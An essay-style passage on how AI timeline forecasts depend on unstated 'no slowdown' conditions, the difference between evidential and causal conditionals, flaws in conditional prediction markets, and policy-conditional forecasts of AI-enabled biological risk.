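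In the next sentence, they gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. They didn't repeat the condition there, though after the August announcement it presumably still applies. A reader can convert these figures to overall probabilities without knowing more about AI. Someone who thinks a slowdown in time to matter is 30% likely, and that it would rule out the milestone, can multiply both ends of the range by 0.7 to get about 25–46%. If the milestone might arrive despite a slowdown, the overall figures are a little higher.

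The group called for an industry-wide pause after making the forecast, followed by an international agreement. The forecast was therefore also a warning, and the group hoped that its condition would prove false. They must have thought a slowdown was possible, but they published no probability for one.

### What the reports left out

Even the paper's title, which ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits the condition.

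*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody significantly and deliberately slowed frontier research. Its headline leaves out that condition and says only that it may come next year. The Defense One headline of 19 November, which has superintelligent AI arriving perhaps "as soon as next year", has no condition either, and neither does the line beneath it about AI speeding up research and "potentially creating a runaway loop". Nextgov, a sister site that covers government technology, republished Croxton's article with the same headline and line. Both sites are for people who work in or with the American government, so many of their readers have some say in whether a slowdown happens. The headline would have been more useful to them if it had mentioned that the forecast depends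 on there being no such slowdown.

A critic of the forecast also dropped its condition about a slowdown. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) correctly gives the 35–65% range, but then sums it up as "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027". This summary turns a probability that may be below one half into a prediction. It also replaces AI that matches top experts with superintelligence, which the group treats as a separate and later milestone.

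Omitting the condition doesn't weaken Tadepalli's argument. Tadepalli's main objection is that METR measured only how far AI is automating AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that this automation may happen soon but doubt what is predicted to follow, because AI may need data from other fields that it can't collect quickly. The objection would be just as strong if everyone knew that no government would act, because Tadepalli disagrees with the conditional forecast itself. The probability of the condition would matter a lot to someone who read "they predict superintelligence in 2027" and wanted to know what to expect.

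### A date in a recommendation

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It is another detailed scenario, in which the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". *AI 2027*, by contrast, says in its foreword that it aims at predictive accuracy and is not a recommendation. Someone who saw only the two similar titles might conclude that the group had pushed its forecast back by thirteen years.

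In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes a plan in which the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and put them all in data centres that each side can inspect. From the early 2030s, they let companies train stronger AI under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they stop raising it at about the level of the best human minds and use those AIs to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. They go further only when they are very sure of the results, around 2040.

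The plan still contains forecasts, because Alexander says it describes both the best course the group could come up with and what would happen if we took it. The rule for the story was that America makes only good decisions while every other country behaves as it really would. The group therefore assumes that America decides well and forecasts that, on this condition, China would agree. It thinks China's agreement is plausible because China has similar fears and is currently behind in the race.

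Alexander writes that, if the plan goes ahead, the AIs start an intelligence explosion in 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that if the AIs of the time wanted until 2100 to be sure of its safety, people should give them that time. The two dates are therefore not an estimate that the deal would delay superintelligence by exactly ten years.

The group doesn't say how likely the condition is, beyond calling the plan "plausible enough to aim for". Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that it was still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen", which doesn't suggest great confidence. A commenter on the announcement of AI 2040 thought the political assumptions needed much more work. The plan seems to require American leaders to have adopted the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028, and the commenter thought it ignored the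 chance that the government would simply take over the AI companies. Axios correctly reported the plan as a proposal to delay superintelligence, though its headline called it a "warning".

### How long would limits on computing power delay AI?

People discuss limits on computing power more concretely than other ways of slowing AI, because governments can count chips. How much these limits would delay AI depends on how much of its progress comes from more hardware and how much from better algorithms.

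Suppose, as a made-up example, that a milestone needs 1,000 times as much *effective compute* (hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) as the best AI has today. If hardware grows fourfold each year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and the milestone is about 2.8 years away. If hardware is frozen at today's level but algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the milestone is 6.3 years away, a delay of three and a half years. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the freeze also halves the speed of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency takes two years to triple, the milestone is 12.6 years away and the delay is nearly ten years.

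Most of the disagreement about compute limits is therefore about whether better algorithms depend on large experiments. Anthropic's recent acceleration is a hint that they do. Tadepalli argues that the company's growing supply of computing power for experiments probably explains part of it. If so, a cap on chips would slow the algorithms too, and the delay would be closer to the longer one.

The AI Futures Project has one published estimate of this kind, reported in Astral Codex Ten. It thinks the two governments in Plan A could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that if China hid the remaining 1.5% and used them to train the most dangerous AI it could, China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. This conditional forecast is about a secret project with very little hardware, and doesn't cover the effect of a milder limit, such as halving the growth of the largest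 training runs. It will also go out of date because, as Scott Alexander points out, chips and algorithms keep improving, so work that now takes a data centre the size of a city may one day take only a university's equipment.

The group has since changed its model so it can estimate the effect of milder limits. The version in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explicitly simulates the leading company's training runs, partly to predict what would happen if a policy reduced the computing power available for them.

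The delay also depends on the milestone. In Plan A, AI reaches the level of the best human minds in the mid-2030s and the governments choose to stop there, so superintelligence arrives years later. The claim that a slowdown would delay AI by ten years might therefore be true of superintelligence but false of a system that can do most office jobs.

### Conditions in survey questions

When AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2023, it asked them to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. The median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task depends on that assumption. The assumption clearly rules out a nuclear war, but it is much less clear whether it rules out a treaty against large training runs. Some researchers would call such a treaty a major disruption to science, while others would say that science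 was continuing as usual in other fields, or that the disruption wasn't *negative*. Some respondents may therefore have allowed for such a treaty in their forecasts while others excluded it, and the 2047 figure doesn't show how many did each.

The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 medians, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are conditional only on AGI arriving this century, not on any policy. The question doesn't tell panelists to ignore wars, bans or treaties, so they should have allowed for those possibilities. The institute also asked them what might enable or block AGI.

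The medians in the two surveys are only three years apart, but this doesn't show that the experts agree, because the two groups answered different questions. The researchers in 2023 left out disruptions to science and could answer "never", while the panel in 2026 had to count disruptions and leave out every future in which AGI doesn't arrive by 2100. The definitions of the milestones also differ. If both groups had answered the same question, their dates might have been further apart or closer together.

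Forecasting questions can also state their conditions explicitly. METR (2025) described a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The survey asked how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions. METR wanted to learn how to interpret its tests of AI's research abilities and where experts disagreed most. This design is good for finding disagreements because everyone answers under the same conditions, but a survey of eighteen people can't show what the field as a whole believes.

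Some researchers object to asking for predictions at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2023 survey treated AI researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They say that asking each researcher for a probability reveals little about how diverse and uncertain researchers' views are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Research on earlier technologies suggests that the people closest to a technology are usually more uncertain about it than those one step further away.

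Their own survey, run in the summer of 2024 with 4,260 usable responses, asked instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of those who answered named existential risk. About 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation.

The objection has some force for timelines. Asking when AGI will arrive encourages people to treat the date as fixed, when it partly depends on choices that researchers, companies and governments have yet to make. Stating a policy condition partly fixes this. But the 3% from the alternative question doesn't measure how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, because someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone may still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. A legislator deciding how fast to act also still needs an estimate of the date. And O'Donovan and colleagues collected their answers more than two years ago,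 which is a long time in this field.

They prefer surveys that ask scientists to reflect on their own field, such as a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In that survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This claim is also conditional, but on a research method. It leaves open whether a new method will produce AGI, and when. The 76% is the share of respondents who held this view, not a probability, so it doesn't mean that scaling has a 24% chance of working.

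### Conditions inside the milestone

A forecaster can put a policy assumption into the definition of the milestone, where readers are even less likely to notice it. Anthropic has predicted that very powerful AI will exist by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers what would prove this wrong. One test is whether AI could automate a substantial share, perhaps more than a quarter, of the white-collar work Americans can do remotely, if companies devoted enough AI to it "and regulation didn't prevent this".

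In that clause, "regulation" covers only laws about the *use* of AI. If Congress forbade AI to practise law or prepare tax returns, Anthropic's prediction could still come true, because it is about what the systems would be able to do. A law against *training* such a system, however, would make the prediction fail, because the system would never exist and the wording makes no exception for this case. Redwood suggests treating the prediction as clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't meet any of its tests.

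### How safe is the no-slowdown assumption?

A forecaster who leaves out slowdowns makes only a small mistake if they are very unlikely. In the autumn of 2026, it became harder to argue that they were, because the companies themselves began to ask for one. In September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. He wanted outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common safety standards among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Ferguson (2026) was somewhat alarmed that nearly everyone seemed to agree with Amodei almost overnight, because he expects rational decisions about an issue to stop when everybody starts talking about it.

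On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit ("OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get", The Next Web, November 2026). They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate and published his company's figures on that measure in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026). He also argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

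Two rivals have said they would like a slowdown, but none has happened yet. They have begun to disagree about how to measure one, and an agreement between them wouldn't bind anyone else. Still, a forecaster who thought a slowdown before the end of 2028 was 5% likely might reasonably raise that estimate to 25%. With the conditional probabilities from the first example, that would lower the overall chance of AGI by then from 67% to 55%.

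How much a policy proposal should change a forecast depends on the milestone. Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability could delay superintelligence for years, but they might never affect an Automated Coder, which only has to replace a company's human engineers. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is between those two milestones, and an early limit might or might not stop it.

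"No slowdown" presumably means no *further* slowdown, since the American government already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and local authorities delay data centres by refusing permits. Forecasters rarely say which existing obstacles they expect to remain. Taken literally, "as fast as is technically feasible" would require removing all of them.

### Which figure should forecasters publish?

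The best argument for conditional forecasts is that they separate questions that require different expertise. The AI Futures Project's staff have spent years studying how AI systems improve, but have no special knowledge of how Congress or the Chinese Communist Party will behave. If they publish a forecast conditional on a particular policy, a political scientist can multiply the forecast probability by their own estimate of how likely that policy is. A political scientist who sees only a careful estimate of the technology already mixed with a guess about politics can't replace the guess with a better one.

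Conditional forecasts are also more useful to the people who decide the policy. A senator choosing how to vote on a slowdown learns little from an overall 46%, because that figure already includes a guess about how senators will vote. The senator needs the conditional forecasts of 70% and 10%, though even these may not show what the vote would change, because a forecast that assumes a policy doesn't necessarily estimate the policy's effect.

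Most people, unlike senators, have to plan around whatever AI policy turns out to be. A student choosing a degree, or a city deciding whether to build a new office district, can't affect that policy, so the 46% is the right figure for them. The 70% would lead them to prepare for something that is more likely than not to happen later, if at all. Forecasters also use their own numbers this way. The AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo wrote in February 2024, "I expect to need the money sometime in the next 3 years," because he gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by then. His reasoning only makes sense if the 50% was for the actual world.

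Reluctance to forecast politics is also a weaker excuse than it seems for not estimating the chance of a slowdown. A forecaster who declines leaves the estimate to readers, who have usually thought about it even less. Many of them will take the conditional figure as the final answer, which amounts to giving a slowdown zero probability. The forecaster's rough guess would almost certainly be better than that.

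So the sensible course is to publish the conditional forecasts with a rough probability for the condition, perhaps taken from someone who studies politics. "70% by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI down, 10% if somebody does, and I'd guess a 40% chance that somebody does" is hardly longer than most of the sentences people now quote, and both the senator and the student can use it. If there is room for only one figure and the audience is the general public, it should be the overall probability, because the condition will probably be dropped before the forecast reaches them.

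### Published claims, sorted

The last claim in the table has a condition but no date. The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a conditional prediction about superintelligence. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, they decline to say when that might happen. They write that it could take ten years, or a breakthrough could come tomorrow. They are wary of confident dates partly because superforecasters once gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. People can accept or reject the book's thesis whether they expect superintelligence next year or in 2060. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building it, so that the condition is never met.

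Paul Christiano's November claim about a takeover by AIs has a less obvious condition. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks the world is "on pace" for the rapid progress that could lead to a takeover, and he calls for a pause. "On pace" suggests he is describing what happens if things continue as they are.

In the table, only the Forecasting Research Institute gives a probability for its condition, and that condition isn't a policy. For the claims that depend on policy, readers have to estimate for themselves how likely the policy is.

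| Claim | Milestone | Form | Condition | Stated probability of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI 2027, April 2025 | AGI | Scenario set in the modal year, 2027 | No government or self-imposed slowdown, listed in a supplement | None |
| AI Futures Project, January 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Kokotajlo's median, December 2030 | None stated; the group later said this had been unclear | Not applicable |
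| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median, November 2027, with 10% and 90% dates | AI advances as fast as is technically feasible | None |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | "Likely" in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | None |
| AI Futures Project, AI 2040, July 2026 | Superintelligence | Recommendation, with 2040 as the date in the story | The United States chooses wisely and China agrees to a deal | None; "plausible enough to aim for" |
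| AI Impacts survey of researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median, 2047 | Science continues without major negative disruption | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | Experts' median, 2050 | The panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% (median expert) |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research would test it | AI able to do a large share of remote white-collar work | Single date, early 2027 | Regulation doesn't prevent its use | None |
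| Christiano, reported by Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Takeover by AIs | Possibility within 6 to 12 months, no probability | Tacit: the present pace continues | None |
| Patel, reported by Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superintelligence | "Expects" it by 2030, no probability | None stated | Not applicable |
| If Anyone Builds It, 2025 | Death of everyone on Earth | Flat prediction without a date | Somebody builds superintelligence | None |

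## Does a forecast conditional on a policy say what the policy would cause?

A forecast conditional on a policy doesn't always tell us what the policy would cause. A senator who wants to delay AGI might compare the probability of AGI by a given date with and without a slowdown, and vote for the option with the lower probability. That could be the wrong vote, because a government's decision to slow AI down may also be evidence that it has seen signs AGI is near. Similarly, an evacuation is evidence that a town may flood, even though evacuations don't cause floods.

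"The chance of AGI given a slowdown" can mean either the chance someone should assign to AGI after *learning* that a government has adopted a slowdown, or the chance that would result if somebody *imposed* one and changed nothing else.

### "If he didn't" and "if he hadn't"

Philosophers illustrate the difference with two sentences about the murder of President Kennedy, a pair that goes back to Ernest Adams in 1970:

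- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Nearly everyone accepts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because somebody certainly killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is true only if there was something like a backup gunman, which most people doubt. The first sentence is an *evidential* conditional. To judge it, we keep everything we know about the actual world and suppose that Oswald is innocent. The second is a *causal* conditional. To judge it, we go back to just before the shooting, remove Oswald's shot and work out what would have happened next.

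English distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal claims fairly well when they are about the past, but hardly at all when they are about the future. "If Congress passes a slowdown, AGI will probably arrive by 2030" could be either. The word "would" doesn't settle it, because someone who says "If Congress passed a slowdown, I would expect AGI soon" probably means that the slowdown would be a sign that Congress had seen something alarming.

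P(A | B) is the evidential probability of A given B. The causal probability is written P(A | do(B)), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" means that someone makes B true whatever would otherwise have happened. P(A | B) leaves out every future in which B is false. To find P(A | do(B)), a forecaster keeps all the futures, makes B true in each, and works out what would then happen.

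### A slowdown that seems to bring AGI closer

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is either close or far, with a 50% chance of each. The government knows more than the forecaster does, and is much more likely to act if AGI is close:

| | Chance of a slowdown | Chance of AGI by 2030 with a slowdown | Chance of AGI by 2030 without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is close | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| AGI is far | 10% | 5% | 10% |

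The slowdown works in both rows. Now picture 2,000 equally likely futures, half of them close and half far:

| | Futures with a slowdown | AGI by 2030 in these | Futures without one | AGI by 2030 in these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is close | 600 | 300 | 400 | 320 |
| AGI is far | 100 | 5 | 900 | 90 |
| Total | 700 | 305 | 1,300 | 410 |

AGI arrives in 305 of the 700 futures with a slowdown (44%) and in 410 of the 1,300 without one (32%). This gap of 12 percentage points doesn't show that the slowdown makes AGI more likely, because the two groups also differ in how often AGI is close. It is close in 600 of the 700 futures with a slowdown, but in only 400 of the 1,300 without one.

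To find the slowdown's effect, we compare all 2,000 futures with it and without it. With the slowdown, AGI arrives in 500 of the close futures and 50 of the far ones, which is 27.5% of the total. Without it, AGI arrives in 800 of the close futures and 100 of the far ones, which is 45%. The slowdown therefore cuts the chance of AGI by 17.5 percentage points.

Written out, the two calculations differ only in their weights:

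P(A | B) = P(A | B, close) × P(close | B) + P(A | B, far) × P(far | B) = 0.5 × 0.857 + 0.05 × 0.143 = 0.436

P(A | do(B)) = P(A | B, close) × P(close) + P(A | B, far) × P(far) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.275

The evidential version uses the chance that AGI is close *once we hear of the slowdown*, which is 86%. The causal version uses the original 50%, because a slowdown doesn't change how close AGI was to begin with. The causal calculation is valid here because closeness is the only *confounder* in the example, meaning the only thing that affects both the government's decision and the arrival of AGI.

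Conditional forecasts can understate or overstate a policy's effect, depending on why governments act. Suppose that companies close to AGI are rich enough to block most laws, so that the chance of a slowdown is 10% if AGI is close and 60% if it is far. The chance of AGI is then 11% given a slowdown and 58% given none. The slowdown still lowers the chance of AGI by 17.5 points, as before, but the two forecasts differ by 47 points.

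The ambiguity also affects forecasts that assume no slowdown, like those of the AI Futures Project. In the first version of the example, such a forecast would be 32% if the government's inaction counts as evidence that AGI is far off, and 45% if it doesn't. The AI Futures Project presumably means the second, causal kind, since it extends technical trends and doesn't consider what inaction would reveal. A senator deciding how to vote also needs the causal kind. But anyone who wants an overall probability, such as a student planning a career, needs the evidential kind. Weighting the evidential figures, 44% with a slowdown and 32% without, by the chances of each gives the correct total of 36%. Doing the same with the causal figures, 27.5% and 45%, gives 39%.

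Philosophers disagree about which kind people should use to make choices. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the disagreement to how a decision should be set up. Evidential decision theory requires the possible states of the world to be *probabilistically* independent of the acts, and causal decision theory requires them to be *causally* independent. A vote on a slowdown has no effect on whether AGI is close, so the two are causally independent, but they aren't probabilistically independent for a forecaster who treats the vote as a clue.

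The dispute matters less to a senator who has read the briefings that would move the government to act, because that senator already has the evidence that an outsider would infer from the vote. Once the senator knows that AGI is close, both kinds of conditional give 50% with a slowdown and 80% without. But relying on a conditional forecast from someone who hasn't read the briefings could mislead the senator.

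### Choosing policies by betting on them

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, and the price is roughly the traders' probability for the event. In a *conditional* prediction market, everyone gets their money back unless a stated condition comes true. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions, and first posted the proposal on 25 April 1996, according to his *My Best Idea* (Hanson 2026). A company considering firing its chief executive would run one market on its share price if the executive goes and another if the executive stays, then compare the two prices. Hanson calls the same scheme *futarchy* when a government uses it.

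These contracts are a form of the called-off bet, an idea of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Fusco (2024), in *Decision and Tenable Conditionals*, sets out how to price one. Applied to a contract on AGI by 2030 that is void unless there is a slowdown, the fair price k satisfies

k = P(AGI and slowdown) × $1 + P(no slowdown) × k

The last term is the refund. Solving for k gives P(AGI and slowdown) / P(slowdown), which is P(AGI | slowdown). In the example above, that is 44 cents, and the matching contract for no slowdown should cost 32 cents. A government that wanted to delay AGI and relied on these prices would therefore reject the slowdown, even though it would work.

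Better traders wouldn't fix this, because traders profit by treating the slowdown as a clue. A trader who knew that an imposed slowdown would reduce the chance to 27.5%, and therefore sold the first contract for 30 cents, would lose about 14 cents on average each time the sale stood.

Hanson knew of the problem early on and listed "decision selection bias" among the potential difficulties in an old set of slides, *Conditional Markets*. The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* uses the example of an American election in which the bias leads a country governed by such markets to the wrong choice. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compared the markets to observational studies in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), felt that this had convinced almost nobody, and argued the point again in 2025.

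Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* uses the example of Tesla's board firing Elon Musk. Suppose Musk is a slightly bad chief executive, so replacing him would raise the share price a little, but traders have heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates him. If she fired him, the rumour would probably be true, and she might go on to damage the company to reduce his wealth. The share price would then be lower in the market conditional on his being fired than in the one conditional on his staying, even though firing him would in itself be good for the company.

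Dynomight uses two coins to argue that conditional prices can mislead even if the board is bound to follow them, so that nobody's motives matter. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads on each flip. Coin B is rigged to give the same result every time, and there is a 59% chance that this result is heads. People bet on whether each coin will land heads, the organiser flips whichever has the higher price, and bets on the other are void. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but a contract on B is worth more to anyone who expects the truth about B to come out before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the contract pays. If it always lands tails, its price falls and the buyer gets a refund. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market in which the truth about B came out a day before the close, and people bid B far above A.

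Dynomight also gives a proof that no payout formula can fix a market that voids its bets whenever the final price is too low. Two people can agree about everything that happens when the bets stand but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. They would pay the same for a contract, so no one can tell from the price which of them is right. Dynomight would still like more of these markets, as long as people treat the prices like observational statistics.

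### How serious is the flaw?

Hanson accepts the mathematics. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he writes that a decision needs estimates of what each option would cause, but the markets estimate outcomes conditional on each option. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, his answer to Dynomight, he argues that the bias arises only when traders set the price, new information then comes out, and somebody decides after that. Both versions of the coin game he analyses follow this order, which he advises avoiding.

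He suggests several ways to avoid it:

- *Let insiders trade.* If people who have seen the government's evidence can bet, the prices will include that evidence. In the slowdown example, the two contracts would move to 50 and 80 cents if AGI is close, or to 5 and 10 cents if it is far. The difference in price is then the true effect of the slowdown.
- *Decide at a known moment, straight after the prices settle.* Traders then needn't worry about what the decision-maker will learn later. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can run a market before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options.
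- *Decide at random now and then.* An official could roll two dice in public and, on a double one, let a coin decide the policy. Contracts that count only in that case would cost 27.5 and 45 cents in the slowdown example, because a coin knows nothing about AGI.

Hanson also suggests a less burdensome alternative to random policies, in which a government randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have made. He expects this to give good estimates for the option of not changing anything. A commenter asked whether the contracts would have to be conditional on the random rejection, and in the slowdown example they would. If the government randomly drops 5% of its slowdowns, the ordinary no-slowdown contract rises only from about 32 to 33 cents, because in most futures without a slowdown the government still never wanted one. A contract that counts only when the government randomly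 drops a slowdown would cost 70 cents. The slowdown contract costs 44 cents, so the estimated cut is 26 points, which is correct for futures in which the government wants to act.

A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that letting the market decide doesn't help either, because the market can create the bias by itself. Suppose somebody proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull for Times Square. It would be a waste of money, but traders may think a market would approve something so frivolous only if the economy were strong. They will then pay more for contracts on national welfare given approval, which gets the bull approved. Conversely, a bailout that might do a lot of good could be rejected because traders will take its approval as a sign of a coming crisis.

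The strength of this effect is hard to estimate because it depends on what traders believe about each other. The essay concedes that the effect shrinks when everyone is well informed about the economy. The essay's only large-scale evidence, which it calls circumstantial, comes from markets that Ford ran in the mid-2000s on possible new car features.

Still, a slowdown of AI looks a lot like the bailout. Governments would impose one mainly because AI had begun to look close or dangerous, so traders would have good reason to treat a slowdown as a sign that it was. Hanson's best remedy, trading by insiders, would require staff at AI companies to bet on what their unreleased models can do, and their employers would probably forbid it. The flaw seems serious for this decision, though Hanson may be right that it is minor for most business decisions.

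### Paying for honest forecasts about options nobody picks

Experts may also have a reason to lie, even if they know exactly what each option would cause. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The manager pays experts for improving on the market's current estimates, which give developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. One expert thinks A's chance is 70% and agrees with the market about B.

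If the expert is honest, the manager hires B. The expert then earns nothing, because the figure for B was already right and the correction to A's figure is never tested. But if the expert lies and says B has less than a 70% chance, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert gets paid for correcting A's figure.

Chen and colleagues proved that honest forecasting is always an expert's best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. In their method, the manager chooses at random, usually picking the developer the forecasts favour, and divides each expert's score by the probability that the chosen developer had. If A had a 10% chance and is hired, the scores for A are multiplied by ten. On average, each expert then gets the same score as if the manager could test both developers, so nobody gains by trying to influence the choice.

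The same division removes the confounding in the slowdown example. If bets on a slowdown are scaled by 1/0.6 when AGI is close and by 1/0.1 when it is far, the 600 close futures and the 100 far ones have the same total weight. The fair price then falls from 44 cents to 27.5 cents, which matches the causal estimate.

The drawback is that somebody must sometimes choose an option that looks bad. As the chance of this approaches zero, the most the organiser could have to pay out grows without limit. The proof also assumes that forecasters care only about their average winnings from the market, which wouldn't be true of an AI company betting on its own regulation. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact odds, but they must trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. It is hard to imagine a legislature earning that trust over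 an AI treaty, because it would have to be willing to pass or reject one by lottery.

### Forecasting biological risk under different policies

The most detailed example of policy-conditional forecasting is about a risk from AI, not timelines. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change under various conditions.

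| Condition | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a dangerous laboratory task | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% |

The first safeguard is that AI companies protect their models against *jailbreaking*, in which users trick a model into ignoring its rules. The second is a law that makes sellers of synthetic genetic material screen their customers and orders.

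It is unclear whether the institute wanted evidential or causal conditionals, because its published summaries use the language of both. They give the risk "conditional on" a capability, which sounds evidential, but they also describe how capabilities "would change" the risk and how safeguards "could substantially reduce" it. A memo on the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, words the condition as certain results being "achieved in the first quarter of 2026". A respondent can't tell from any of this whether to treat the result as news about AI progress in general or to imagine that only that one ability changed.

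The difference could be large for the first condition. Most respondents didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. If they learned that it had happened by early 2026, they would conclude that AI was improving much faster than they had thought, and would worry about many of its other abilities. Part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may be due to that inference rather than to the effects of the tested skill.

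Confounding matters less for the safeguards, because the institute asked respondents to assume the dangerous capability both with and without them. That removes one confounder, as looking only at the close futures does in the slowdown example, but not all of them. For example, a government might pass a screening law because of a near miss, which would make the law a sign of danger. The fall to 0.4% suggests that respondents were thinking mostly about what the safeguards would do. If so, their forecast is an untested causal judgment by people who know the field.

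The first condition has already come true. Working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists in April 2025. The experts may not now put the risk at 1.5%, however. If that figure was evidential, a respondent who had learned nothing else should adopt it, but they needn't if it was causal. When the institute surveyed a different group later in 2025, the median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Perhaps the second group was less worried to start with, or hadn't heard about the result. People may also find a hypothetical test result more alarming than a real one.

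An earlier study by the institute, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), was plainly evidential. Eight forecasters said how their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 would change if they learned that various events had or hadn't happened. The researchers ranked the events by how much each was expected to shift the forecasts, taking its likelihood into account. A question about restrictions on computing power ranked near the bottom of the published comparison, with 0.13% of the maximum score. The score could be this low even if the forecasters thought such restrictions would be useful. If the government in the slowdown example acts 34% of the time when AGI is close, instead of 60%, the chance of AGI is about 40% whether or not it acts. The forecaster would then learn nothing about AGI from news of the slowdown, although the policy still cuts the chance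 by 17.5 points.

A survey could avoid the confusion by asking respondents for two forecasts. They would first suppose they had learned that Congress had passed a screening law, and their forecast would be the evidential figure. They would then suppose that Congress had passed the same law for reasons unrelated to the level of danger, and this forecast would be close to the causal figure. The difference between the two forecasts would show how much of a warning sign each respondent takes the law to be.

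### Forecasts of a randomised trial

A randomised trial can check a causal forecast because the researchers impose the condition themselves. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly gave 153 novices either internet access alone or internet access plus AI models, and measured how many could complete a series of laboratory tasks. Because the assignment was random, who got the AI did not depend on talent or motivation.

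In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result.

| | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
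| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. They were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed. The trial is weaker evidence that they were as wrong about how much AI helps, because so few people in either group finished. Pooling the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

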